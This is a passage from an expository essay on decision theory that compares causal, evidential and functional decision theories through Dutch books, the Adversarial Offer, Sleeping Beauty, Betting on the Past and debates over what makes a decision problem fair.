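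Functional decision theory (FDT) goes further by focusing on the calculation that produces the agent's act, rather than the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, say that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. They define FDT by analogy with CDT, which tells an agent to consider what would change as an effect of her act and hold everything else fixed. An agent following FDT instead considers what would change if her decision function had a different output.

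They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, even if neither affects the other. A working calculator gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, and so does another on the far side of the world. A seller who runs the buyer's program is like the second calculator. When the buyer considers buying B1, he has to suppose that the program she ran also chose B1, so the box is probably empty. At 75% accuracy, buying has an expected value of −25 cents, so he declines. He takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

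FDT differs from EDT when the correlation is merely statistical. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, so under FDT the agent smokes. This difference could cost the buyer money. In the earlier example, the seller learns from market research that 75% of buyers take the same box, so she leaves that box empty for everyone and fills the other. She has no model of this particular buyer. Unless the other customers choose by the same function as he does, Yudkowsky and Soares's definition seems to imply that he should hold the contents fixed. He then gives each box an even chance of being full, buys one, and loses 25 cents on average, as he would under CDT, whereas under EDT he would decline.

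Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would be true if a mathematical falsehood were true. The buyer needs to reason this way because a deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, so he has to suppose something mathematically false to consider a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But the buyer also has to know which other calculations would change along with his own. The seller's might not, because a seller who is right only 75% of the time may be using a rough model that computes a different function.

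There is some reason to call the result a kind of CDT. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) treats CDT, EDT and timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, as algorithms that calculate expected value in the same way and differ only in how they modify a causal network. Timeless decision theory adds a node for the agent's computation above the node for the act, treats the new node as the decision, and then proceeds as CDT would.

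But subjunctive dependence need not be causal. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens, and they present FDT as a rival to CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer list theories of this kind among the alternatives for people who have abandoned the core of CDT. One could still call such a theory "causal" by defining "affect" so broadly that a choice can affect yesterday's prediction. But the case for two-boxing was that nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and someone who accepts the broader definition can no longer make that argument.

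## Do causal decision theorists lose money when no one predicts them?

Every loss so far has involved a predictor, such as the seller, Death or the Frustrater. A causal decision theorist can therefore blame the setup, since most people would do badly against an opponent who knows what they will do. That defence fails if causal decision theorists also lose money when nobody predicts their choices. The seller's prediction hurts the buyer only because it correlates his choice with the contents of the boxes. Such a correlation could also arise because several agents think alike, because a choice and its payoff have a common cause, or because of the laws of nature.

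### Agents who think alike

In an online comment on Armstrong's repeated game, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that a human bookie could, without a predictor, take money from several very similar CDT agents by exploiting their inability to coordinate. He did not specify the bets or the amounts, but he said he was turning the idea into a paper.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski posted the question *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, and a reader's comment on it describes a game of this kind. Each member of a large group says "sensible" or "exceptional". Saying "sensible" earns $1. Everyone who gave the more common answer then loses $2, and everyone who gave the other answer gains $2.

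| | Most say "sensible" | Most say "exceptional" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "sensible" | −$1 | +$3 |
| Say "exceptional" | +$2 | −$2 |

The comment doesn't mention a way to refuse, but a follower of CDT would play even if he could refuse and keep his money. Let q be his credence that most people say "sensible", and suppose the group is so large that his own answer won't decide the majority. Then

U("sensible") = 3 − 4q

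U("exceptional") = 4q − 2

The expected values of the two answers add up to $1, so at least one answer looks worth 50 cents or more. If 100 players reason identically, they all give the same answer, and each loses $1 or $2 that he could have kept. They lose this money voluntarily, even though nobody predicted their answers. Lewis's comparison doesn't excuse the loss, because anyone who refused to play faced the same majority and lost nothing.

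However, the correlation has to be strong, because the house makes money only if more than two-thirds of the players say "sensible" or more than three-fifths say "exceptional". The comment concedes that players might drift towards an even split after enough rounds, in which case the house would lose. Human causal decision theorists would probably split, unlike copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs, which must all give the same answer.

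A certain loss is possible with only two players. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post from 2008, Schwarz pairs an agent with her clone. A fair coin decides whether both their boxes hold $60 or both are empty. Each can open her own box and keep what is inside, but whenever either of them opens an empty box, both pay $40. Under CDT each opens her box, because whatever the clone does, opening it adds

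1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $40 = $10

Beforehand, each can also pay $65 for a bet that pays $140 if the boxes are empty. This is worth $5 on average, so both buy it. Each then ends up with

Full boxes: $60 − $65 = −$5

Empty boxes: −$80 + $75 = −$5

A pair who follow EDT buy the bet but leave the boxes closed, and they gain $5 each on average.

Schwarz thinks the CDT clones choose correctly. Given that her clone opens, an agent who left her own box closed would lose $15 on average if she had bought the bet, and $20 if she hadn't. She can't avoid a loss, because she also pays for her clone's mistakes, so her loss isn't voluntary. A player in the majority game can avoid a loss if he is free to refuse.

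### Sleeping Beauty

The clone could also be the same person on a different day. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. "Halfers" say that her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always expected to wake up. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

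Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Schwarz's version uses the same amounts as the clones' game. On Sunday, Beauty pays $65 for a bet that pays $140 on tails. Each time she wakes, the bookie offers her a $40 ticket that pays $100 on heads. If she is a halfer and follows CDT, each ticket looks worth $10 more than it costs, so she buys one every time. If the coin lands heads, she gains $60 on one ticket and loses $65 on Sunday's bet. If it lands tails, she loses $80 on two tickets and gains $75 on Sunday's bet, so she is $5 poorer either way.

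The bookie relies on her making the same choice whenever she wakes, since she has the same information each time. He doesn't predict what that choice will be. A halfer who follows EDT treats buying a ticket now as evidence that she also buys one on any other awakening. She therefore values the ticket at 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $80 = −$10 and refuses it.

A causal decision theorist who is a thirder would also refuse the ticket, since it is then worth 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40, or about −$6.67. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, tries to rule out this defence with a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT, in a generalised version of the puzzle. Together with Hitchcock's Dutch book, it is meant to show that a follower of CDT can lose for certain with either credence, and so that CDT is at fault. Korzukhin blames the loss on CDT's letting the choice depend on the values of "epistemically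 impossible outcomes", which the agent knows will not happen.

Hitchcock's case illustrates the diagnosis. Suppose Beauty is a halfer and is sure that she buys a ticket on any other awakening. CDT then compares these two values, leaving out Sunday's bet:

Buy now: 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $80 = −$10

Refuse now: 1/2 × $0 − 1/2 × $40 = −$20

The $40 in the second line is what she would lose if the coin landed tails and she bought a ticket on only one of the two days. She knows this won't happen, because her two choices will match. If she considered only matching choices, refusing would be worth $0 and she would refuse.

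Schwarz would keep the $40 in the calculation, since he thinks an agent should treat her choices at other times like another person's. This is harder to accept here than with the clones, because both choices are Beauty's and she could have kept all her money by refusing every bet. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant in which followers of EDT also lose money, whichever credence they have.

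### Buying a bet before the decision and selling it during the decision

Demski looked for a Dutch book that would work whenever causal and evidential expectations differ, for whatever reason. His first attempt, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), adds two trades to Death in Damascus, with survival worth 1. As the man chooses a city, he can pay 1 for a side bet that pays 3 if he survives. He is undecided between the cities, so under CDT he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving and expects the bet to gain him 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Once he has chosen, he expects to die, so he accepts when the bookie offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives.

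| | He dies | He survives |
|---|---|---|
| Side bet | −1 | +2 |
| Second trade | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

He buys the bet even if he foresees the second trade, because refusing the bet wouldn't stop the bookie from offering that trade. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's refund scheme, by contrast, foreseeing the second trade would have stopped the buyer.

The bookie in this case doesn't predict the agent, but Death does. A commenter doubted that the method would work in other cases. In his example, an agent can go left, worth 0, or right, worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray is worth −1,000. She would go right only if a ray disrupted her, so going right is strong evidence of a hit but doesn't cause one. To exploit the difference between evidence and causation, the bookie has to make her go right, for instance by charging 1 for a bet that pays 12 if she goes right and no ray has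 hit her. But going right with the bet is worth about 12 − 1 − 10 = 1, which gives her a good reason to go right, so doing so is no longer evidence of a ray.

Demski answered by reversing the order of the trades and reducing the stakes. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 units if she goes right and a ray has hit her. While deciding, she gives up the bet for a tenth of a millionth of a unit. She loses nine-tenths of a millionth of a unit, and the stakes are too small to change which way she goes.

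His revised argument of 2020 turns this order into a general recipe. Let U be how well things go for the agent apart from any bets. For some act a, let cdt(a) be the value of U that she expects by CDT's reckoning and edt(a) the value she expects conditional on doing a. Suppose cdt(a) is higher. The recipe has two steps:

1. Before she decides, the bookie sells her a bet that pays cdt(a) − U if she does a and nothing otherwise. (A negative payment means that she pays him.) At this point she is only forecasting her act, so the bet is worth P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)) to her. The bookie charges an amount 2d, which is less than this.
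2. While she is deciding, he offers to buy the bet back for d. If she is considering a, she now expects U to be cdt(a), so the bet looks worth nothing. If she is considering any other act, the bet won't pay. She sells it back either way and has lost d.

If edt(a) is higher, the bookie reverses the sign of the payment. He needs to know her credences and expectations, but not what she will do.

The smoking lesion problem gives an example with no predictor at all (the numbers are an illustration, not Demski's). Suppose smoking is worth 5 to someone and cancer costs him 100. He thinks he is 50% likely to smoke. His credence that he will get cancer is 0.4 if he smokes and 0.2 if he doesn't, because of the lesion, so overall it is 0.3. Then

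cdt(smoke) = 5 − 0.3 × 100 = −25

edt(smoke) = 5 − 0.4 × 100 = −35

The bookie's bet pays him 70 if he smokes and gets cancer, and costs him 30 if he smokes and doesn't. Beforehand, the bet is worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30) = 5 to him, so he pays 2 for it. While he decides whether to smoke, under CDT he uses 0.3 as the chance of cancer, so the bet is worth 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 = 0 if he smokes. He sells it back for 1, losing 1 overall whether or not he smokes.

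Like the buyer who paid on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer, the man learns nothing between the two trades. The lesion takes the predictor's place, since it correlates smoking with cancer. To lose money, he must also be unsure what he will do. Under CDT he ought to smoke, and if he knows that he will, his credence in cancer is already 0.4 and the two expectations are the same. Demski concedes that the argument doesn't apply to an agent who knows what he will do, and that the possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable. If the man had only a 1% chance of smoking but the gap between the expectations were still 10, the bookie could make less than 0.05.

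Demski replies that real agents are seldom certain of their own choices, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to people who don't always follow it, so CDT should not recommend a Dutch book to someone who is unsure. Another commenter objects with the case of an agent who is unsure because his hand might slip. He intends to abstain and to sell back the bet. If his hand slips and he smokes, he may also fail to sell the bet, and he would then still hold it in the case he bought it for, so the bookie is no longer guaranteed a profit. Demski accepts that such an agent escapes the Dutch book, and maintains only that CDT recommends it to him.

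This makes Demski's argument weaker against CDT than the Adversarial Offer, which works whatever credences the buyer has. He concludes that an agent's causal expectations should equal her evidential ones for any act she might actually take, and he doesn't treat the argument as a victory for EDT. Few defenders of two-boxing would accept his conclusion.

### Bets on the past and the laws

Ahmed's best-known case without a predictor, Betting on the Past, uses the laws of nature instead. In a draft titled *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. Both bets are on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

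| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is sure that the laws are deterministic, and she also believes she is free to take either bet. If she lowers her hand, she takes Bet 2, P is true, and she wins $1. If she raises it, she takes Bet 1, P is false, and she loses $1. But P is about the distant past, which she can't affect now, and Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Under CDT she therefore takes Bet 1, knowing that she will lose $1. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that she should take Bet 2.

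The correlation is perfect, and nobody forecasts her choice or sets the payoffs in response to it. But the case challenges causal dominance as well as CDT's formula, so a two-boxer can give the familiar answer that if P is false, Bet 2 would have cost her $10. Ahmed can reply that no world with these laws contains that outcome. Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's intuition about the case. He also objects to the simple version, in which P is the proposition that the past causes her to lower her hand. P then implies that she lowers it, so it is unclear whether P is outside her control. Ahmed's longer statement of P is meant to make its truth depend only on the distant past.

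Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns the difficulty into a proof. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that you think more likely true than false. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now. Elga considers two choices:

- In Betting on the Laws, you care only about being right. Raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. It seems obvious that you should endorse D.
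- In Newcomb on the Past, you get a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if you keep your hand down. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer keeps it down.

Elga shows that no "suppositional" theory can recommend both. These theories, which include EDT and the standard versions of CDT, weight each outcome by its probability on the supposition that you take the option. Write the probabilities as follows:

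| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros are there because, if D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true. Endorsing D is better than denying it only if

a > d + f

Keeping your hand down must be better in Newcomb on the Past however large M is compared with T. That requires H to be at least as probable on the supposition that you keep your hand down:

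d ≥ a + b

Since no probability is negative, the first condition implies that a is greater than d, and the second implies that it isn't. Causal decision theorists therefore have to give up one of the two recommendations or stop valuing options in this way.

The difficulty arises because CDT compares an agent's options while holding fixed what she can't affect. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, this seems to include the past and the laws. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what she does, so she can't hold both fixed and suppose that she does anything else.

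Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), blame the usual treatment of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if you had acted differently. Combining this treatment with CDT implies that you should deny Newtonian physics however confident you are that it is true. They propose keeping CDT and changing the treatment. Joyce responds that if D is true, one of the two options is impossible, so the agent isn't facing a real decision and the dominance argument doesn't apply.

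In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) tries to keep both of Elga's recommendations. She treats the laws as a predictor and points out that an agent's credences change as she deliberates. In one example, a woman in Hoboken can stay there or go to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. If she starts out 75% confident of staying, then staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. She leans towards staying, and the more she leans that way, the better staying looks. In a Newcomb problem with the same two options and the same starting credences, she would go to Secaucus and become confident that the predictor had expected her to.

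According to Fusco, Elga's proof shows only that no single set of credences can support both choices at the moment of action. The agent can begin both problems with the same credences and end with different ones, because the prizes are different. If she faces both problems at once, she has a third problem with the prizes added together. Keeping her hand down then dominates only if T is larger than the prize for being right about D. Otherwise, a two-boxer may raise her hand.

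Changes in the agent's credences don't seem to remove the difficulty. Suppose she has decided to endorse D and is confident that H and D are both true. If she holds the past fixed and supposes that she keeps her hand down, a law must fail, which makes D false. Denying D would then have been right too, so she has no reason to prefer endorsing it. If she holds the laws fixed instead, she can endorse D, but in Newcomb on the Past, the past would then be different if she raised her hand, and she would win M. This is true whatever credences she ends up with, as long as she still thinks D more likely than not. Fusco says that her approach needn't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, and describes a choice in which it makes no difference. But the prizes in that choice depend only on a prediction, while Elga's depend on the laws and the past themselves.

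### News from the future

An agent's evidence about the result of her choice can also come from the result itself. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines an oracle who reports future events as reliably as an ordinary witness reports past ones. He argues that such cases raise no new problem for CDT.

In one of them, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and the oracle says that the coin will land tails. If CDT used the coin's 50% chance of heads, the bet's expected gain would be 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $50 = $25, and the agent would accept a bet that she knew she would lose. Gallow argues that this calculation holds too little fixed when it supposes that she bets. Her bet has no effect on how the coin lands, so she should hold the result fixed as well as the chance. The bet is then worth −$50, so she refuses it under CDT.

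This answer doesn't apply when her choice does affect the result. In Choosing the Chances, she must flip a black coin, which lands heads two-thirds of the time, or a white one, which lands tails two-thirds of the time. She wins $90 if the black coin lands heads and loses $90 if it lands tails. How the white coin lands doesn't affect what she wins or loses. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails.

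If she flips the black coin, she will lose $90. But if she is going to flip the white one, the oracle's report is about that coin, and the black one would have given her the usual two-thirds chance of winning, worth $30 on average. Let c be her credence that she will flip the black coin. Then

U(black) = $30 × (1 − c) − $90 × c = $30 − $120c

U(white) = $0

When c is below 1/4, CDT recommends flipping the black coin. Someone whose c starts at 10% values that flip at $18, so under orthodox CDT she flips the black coin and loses $90. She could have flipped the white coin and lost nothing.

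Gallow thinks this sensitivity to the agent's own expectations is a real problem but an old one, because it is the same decision instability as in Death in Damascus. He also thinks CDT is right about what each choice would achieve. If a friend flips the white coin, an onlooker can correctly say that the friend turned down a good bet, even while knowing that everyone who takes that bet after hearing the oracle loses $90. Orthodox CDT can therefore recommend a certain and voluntary loss even when no one has predicted the choice, though only to an agent who starts out fairly sure that she won't make that choice.

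## Is the offer unfair to causal decision theory, and do its rivals lose too?

For any decision theory, someone could pay people who follow a different one. *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (jaek, 2019) describes an overseer who gives $10 to followers of CDT and nothing to anyone else. If the overseer reversed the rule, only followers of CDT would leave with nothing. Neither rule shows which theory is right, since nobody has to choose anything. A causal decision theorist can object that the Adversarial Offer is a more elaborate version of the same trick, a trap designed for one kind of buyer, and that someone else could design one for followers of EDT or of functional decision theory (FDT), who consider what would happen if their decision function had a different output.

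### Losing money and earning less

Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that users of any decision theory earn less than users of a rival theory in a problem that pays people for using the rival. But they deny that such a problem provides a general way to make people lose money they could have kept.

A simple example shows why the paper is right. Suppose a seller charges $1 for a box that is empty if the buyer follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and holds $3 if he follows any other theory. A buyer who knows that he follows EDT knows that the box is empty, so he declines. If he follows EDT but is only 50% sure that he does, he expects the box to hold $1.50 on average, so he may buy it and lose a dollar because he doesn't know which theory he follows. The seller could instead fine him $1 for following EDT, but the buyer could do nothing to avoid that loss.

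The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has accurate beliefs about himself and the seller, including how well she predicts him, yet CDT recommends a purchase on which he loses money on average. EDT can't recommend such a purchase in a single choice. If declining is sure to pay $0, EDT recommends buying only when the buyer's expected gain, conditional on buying, is at least $0. An observer who knew as much as the buyer would use the same figure to forecast his average gain. CDT uses a different figure, and the seller profits from the difference.

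The distinction doesn't depend on which outcome counts as zero. Suppose everyone who faces Newcomb's predictor must first pay $1,000,000. Most two-boxers then leave $999,000 poorer, but their loss isn't voluntary, because no option is sure to avoid a loss. Someone who takes only the opaque box loses the whole million if it is empty. In the Frustrater, nobody loses money, but an agent who takes a box usually gets nothing when the envelope would have given her $40 for certain. In both the Frustrater and the Adversarial Offer, CDT tells the agent to pass up a guaranteed payoff for an option that pays less on average. In Newcomb's problem, the most an agent can guarantee herself is $1,000, and two-boxing already guarantees that.

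### What may the payoffs depend on?

According to Joar Skalse's comment on jaek's post, Joyce calls Newcomb's problem unfair because followers of EDT and CDT don't face the same problem. The follower of EDT gets to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the follower of CDT has to choose between nothing and $1,000. This complaint is much weaker against the Adversarial Offer. There, the follower of EDT usually faces two full boxes and the follower of CDT usually faces one full and one empty, but the follower of EDT buys neither and keeps his dollar, which the follower of CDT could also have done.

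Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes a decision procedure, as when a predictor rewards only agents who follow the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They think it fair to reward or punish a predicted action, because agents have a say in what they do. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since the predictor leaves the million for anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. The Adversarial Offer is fair too, since the seller responds only to what she expects the buyer to do. A buyer who declined for any reason would keep his dollar.

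In some decision problems, the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. For example, a blackmailer might approach only people who would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares count such problems as fair, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem where the agent's beliefs are accurate. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that they have no neutral definition of fairness to support this claim. The outcome of a fair problem is supposed to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If this means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome depends only on what the agent can control, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because its outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz thinks FDT comes out ahead only on a reading of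 "depends" tailored to it.

It is harder to judge whether the offer is fair when the buyer can toss a coin to choose. A seller who expects a coin toss can leave both boxes empty, and a commenter on Oesterheld's online summary of the offer compared this to punishing an agent for using a particular theory. The commenter thought a predictor should be allowed to forecast the agent's final choice, or sample it a finite number of times, but not to forecast that the agent will randomise, just as it shouldn't be allowed to forecast that the agent will feel wistful while choosing. The restriction matters because a ratifiable mixture always exists when the seller can only take samples. Another commenter objected that people sometimes can predict such things, and that it is bad to lose money when they do. The first replied that the line between fair and unfair is partly a matter of mathematical taste,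 because punishing a theory by name doesn't lead to any interesting theory.

Oesterheld answered that a distribution over choices is behaviour. An agent that is free to randomise chooses a distribution, just as it chooses a box when it can't randomise. The way a program multiplies numbers while it deliberates is not behaviour. He also would not let payoffs depend on a coin that an agent used only to decide which option to evaluate first, if the coin made no difference to what the agent did.

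His comparison is persuasive, because someone could estimate a distribution by making the same offer many times, without knowing how the agent reasons. But a seller who reacts to the slightest chance of randomising can't rely on samples and has to examine the buyer's reasoning, so her behaviour is harder to defend as fair. The original Adversarial Offer avoids this dispute because the buyer has no way to randomise.

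In these discussions, jaek takes the strictest view, doubting that a problem is fair if anyone else in it has the agent's source code or a copy of the agent. According to jaek, an agent whose past choices the predictor has studied has a reason to take one box if it expects many such meetings. If the predictor instead uses statistics about similar agents, the agent has a reason to take one box if it cares enough about what those agents win. But jaek considers it unfair to simulate the agent. This would rule out a seller who runs the buyer's program, but not one who learns her customers' habits from market research. jaek grants that the issue looks different for an AI system, whose creator can copy it and run the copies.

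A reply to the post asks what anyone gains by calling a problem unfair. Its best answer is that it is acceptable for a theory to do badly in situations that never happen if this helps it do better in situations that do. But the danger is that someone who assumes mind reading is impossible can keep losing to anyone who can do it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the related defence that CDT was never meant for offers like theirs, so its failure there doesn't count against it. They expect few decision theorists to accept this, because the offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. They would still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

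The table below applies four standards of fairness to the cases discussed so far. Each row also allows whatever the rows above it allow.

| Payoffs may depend on | Newcomb's problem and the Adversarial Offer | Blackmail aimed only at those who would pay | Empty boxes for anyone expected to toss a coin | $10 for following a named theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
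| What it would choose in other circumstances | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Its distribution over choices | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Its reasoning | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The Adversarial Offer passes all four. A defender of CDT who wants to exclude it needs a standard that also excludes Newcomb's problem.

### Is success a test of rationality?

One could ask which theory's followers do best across the problems they are likely to meet, instead of trying to define fairness. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene defends theories built on this idea, tying rational choice more closely to success than to any particular formula for expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They add that it would be strange if parents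 had to hide the correct theory from their children.

Schwarz replies that the result depends on how one measures success. Someone who already faces a blackmailer does better by following CDT and paying than by following FDT and refusing, but someone known to follow FDT is less likely to face one. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with a successful life would count both effects, but Schwarz thinks the better test of a theory is how well it does in each problem, however the problem came about. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees. He adds that the engineer could also deter blackmailers by building a follower of CDT who is too proud to pay.

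Weatherson argues that followers of EDT can't consistently appeal to success, because in some problems they predictably end up poorer. In his example, a player sees how a fair coin lands and then announces "up" or "down". A demon hears the announcement but can't see the coin, and it tries to guess how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon has predicted almost perfectly what the player will announce after each result. If the announcement surprises it or tells it nothing, it guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of value, are:

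| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible player says "up". After tails, the value of each announcement depends on what the demon predicted she would say after tails:

| Announcement after tails | Demon predicted "up" | Demon predicted "down" |
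|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

The 34 and 22 are averages, because the demon is then guessing at random. A player who follows EDT trusts the prediction, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "down". The demon can now tell from her announcements how the coin landed, so it always guesses correctly. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Gallow's version of CDT compares the sums of the rows, 34 + 40 = 74 and 22 + 44 = 66, so its follower says "up" after tails as well. The demon therefore learns nothing and guesses at random, and the follower averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. But the versions by Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson give the same advice as EDT here, so their followers also average 42.

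The comparison depends on the payoff of 400, which doesn't affect what the player should say after tails under either theory. If that payoff were below 60, followers of EDT would do better. Weatherson concludes that arguments from success measure which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game, although under both EDT and CDT the player should choose by the consequences still open to her.

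In an earlier two-step case by Ian Wells, followers of EDT pay at the first step to restrict their own options at the second. Ahmed objects that comparing them with followers of CDT is unfair, because the two groups have different evidence at the first step about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers expect to find a million and two-boxers expect an empty box. Weatherson's own case avoids the objection because after tails, every player has the same evidence about what she would have done after heads.

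Weatherson's example undermines the argument that one-boxing must be rational because one-boxers are richer. But nobody in his game loses money, so the example doesn't affect the argument from voluntary loss.

### Blackmail by someone who has the agent's code

A case by Soares and Fallenstein, Evidential Blackmail, comes closer to the Adversarial Offer. The agent is a program that has grown rich on the stock market. It sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for his honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. He also has the agent's source code, and uses it to predict perfectly whether the agent would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message in only two situations:

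- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

In the message, the sender explains this rule and asks for the $100 million. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't undo a scandal.

The rule means that an agent that would pay hears from the researcher only when nothing is wrong. When there is a scandal, he stays silent and the agent loses the $150 million anyway. The average losses are

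Agent that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Agent that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Oesterheld and Conitzer's practical argument therefore applies to EDT too, since a researcher who can predict its followers has a reason to seek them out. Before the researcher makes his prediction, the agent would also pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse, much as the buyer pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. But the agent later gets evidence about the scandal from the message, whereas the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday.

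The researcher doesn't need perfect accuracy if he is willing to ask for less. The following extension isn't in the paper. Let a be his accuracy, and suppose it holds given everything the agent knows about itself. Once the agent has the message, its credences in a scandal are

If it refuses: 0.004a / (0.004a + 0.996(1 − a))

If it pays: 0.004(1 − a) / (0.004(1 − a) + 0.996a)

At 90% accuracy these are about 3.5% and 0.04%. Under EDT the agent pays any demand smaller than the difference multiplied by $150 million:

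| Researcher's accuracy | Largest demand the agent would meet |
|---|---|
| 55% | About $0.24 million |
| 75% | About $1.6 million |
| 90% | About $5.2 million |
| 99% | About $43 million |
| 100% | $150 million |

So he would need to be about 99.8% accurate to get $100 million, but like the seller in the Adversarial Offer, he can profit if his predictions are even slightly better than guessing.

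In Evidential Blackmail, whether the agent's loss is voluntary depends on the theory used to judge it. A causal decision theorist will say that there was no scandal, so the agent could have refused and lost nothing. An evidential decision theorist will answer that with a perfect predictor, every agent that refuses after getting the message loses $150 million, so refusing was not a way to avoid a loss. This dispute doesn't arise in the Adversarial Offer, because both theories agree that declining costs nothing and that the buyer should expect to lose money once he has bought a box. This makes the Adversarial Offer a cleaner objection to CDT than Evidential Blackmail is to EDT.

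Followers of EDT can't avoid losing by knowing their own urges better, although Eells used that approach for the smoking lesion. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a survey by Stephen Casper, explains why with a case called XOR Blackmail. An all-knowing blackmailer tells an agent that either it will send him $100 or it has a lesion that will harm it later, but not both. The correlation between paying and not having the lesion is perfect, so the agent's knowledge of its own urges can't weaken it. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help either, because an agent that knew it was going to pay would still prefer to pay.

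The survey also gives the amounts for a Dutch book against EDT without a predictor, based on Conitzer's variant of Sleeping Beauty. One coin determines whether Beauty wakes in a white or a black room on Monday. A second coin determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour, and she doesn't remember Monday. Before the experiment, she accepts a bet that pays $22 if the second coin lands "grey" and costs her $20 if it lands "opposite". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookie offers another bet, which costs her $24 on "grey" and pays $9 on "opposite".

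In such a room she gives "opposite" a credence of 2/3. CDT values the second bet at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, so its follower refuses. Under EDT, accepting now is evidence that she also accepts on the other day if the coin says "opposite", so the bet is worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4 and she accepts. Her total is then

"Grey": $22 − $24 = −$2

"Opposite": −$20 + $9 + $9 = −$2

She could have kept her money by refusing every bet. Someone who follows EDT is therefore safe from voluntary loss in a single choice, but not over a series of choices.

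### When seeing the money makes it disappear

CDT and EDT share a weakness when the agent learns about the prediction before choosing. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, followers of both theories take both boxes whatever they see. An accurate predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other.

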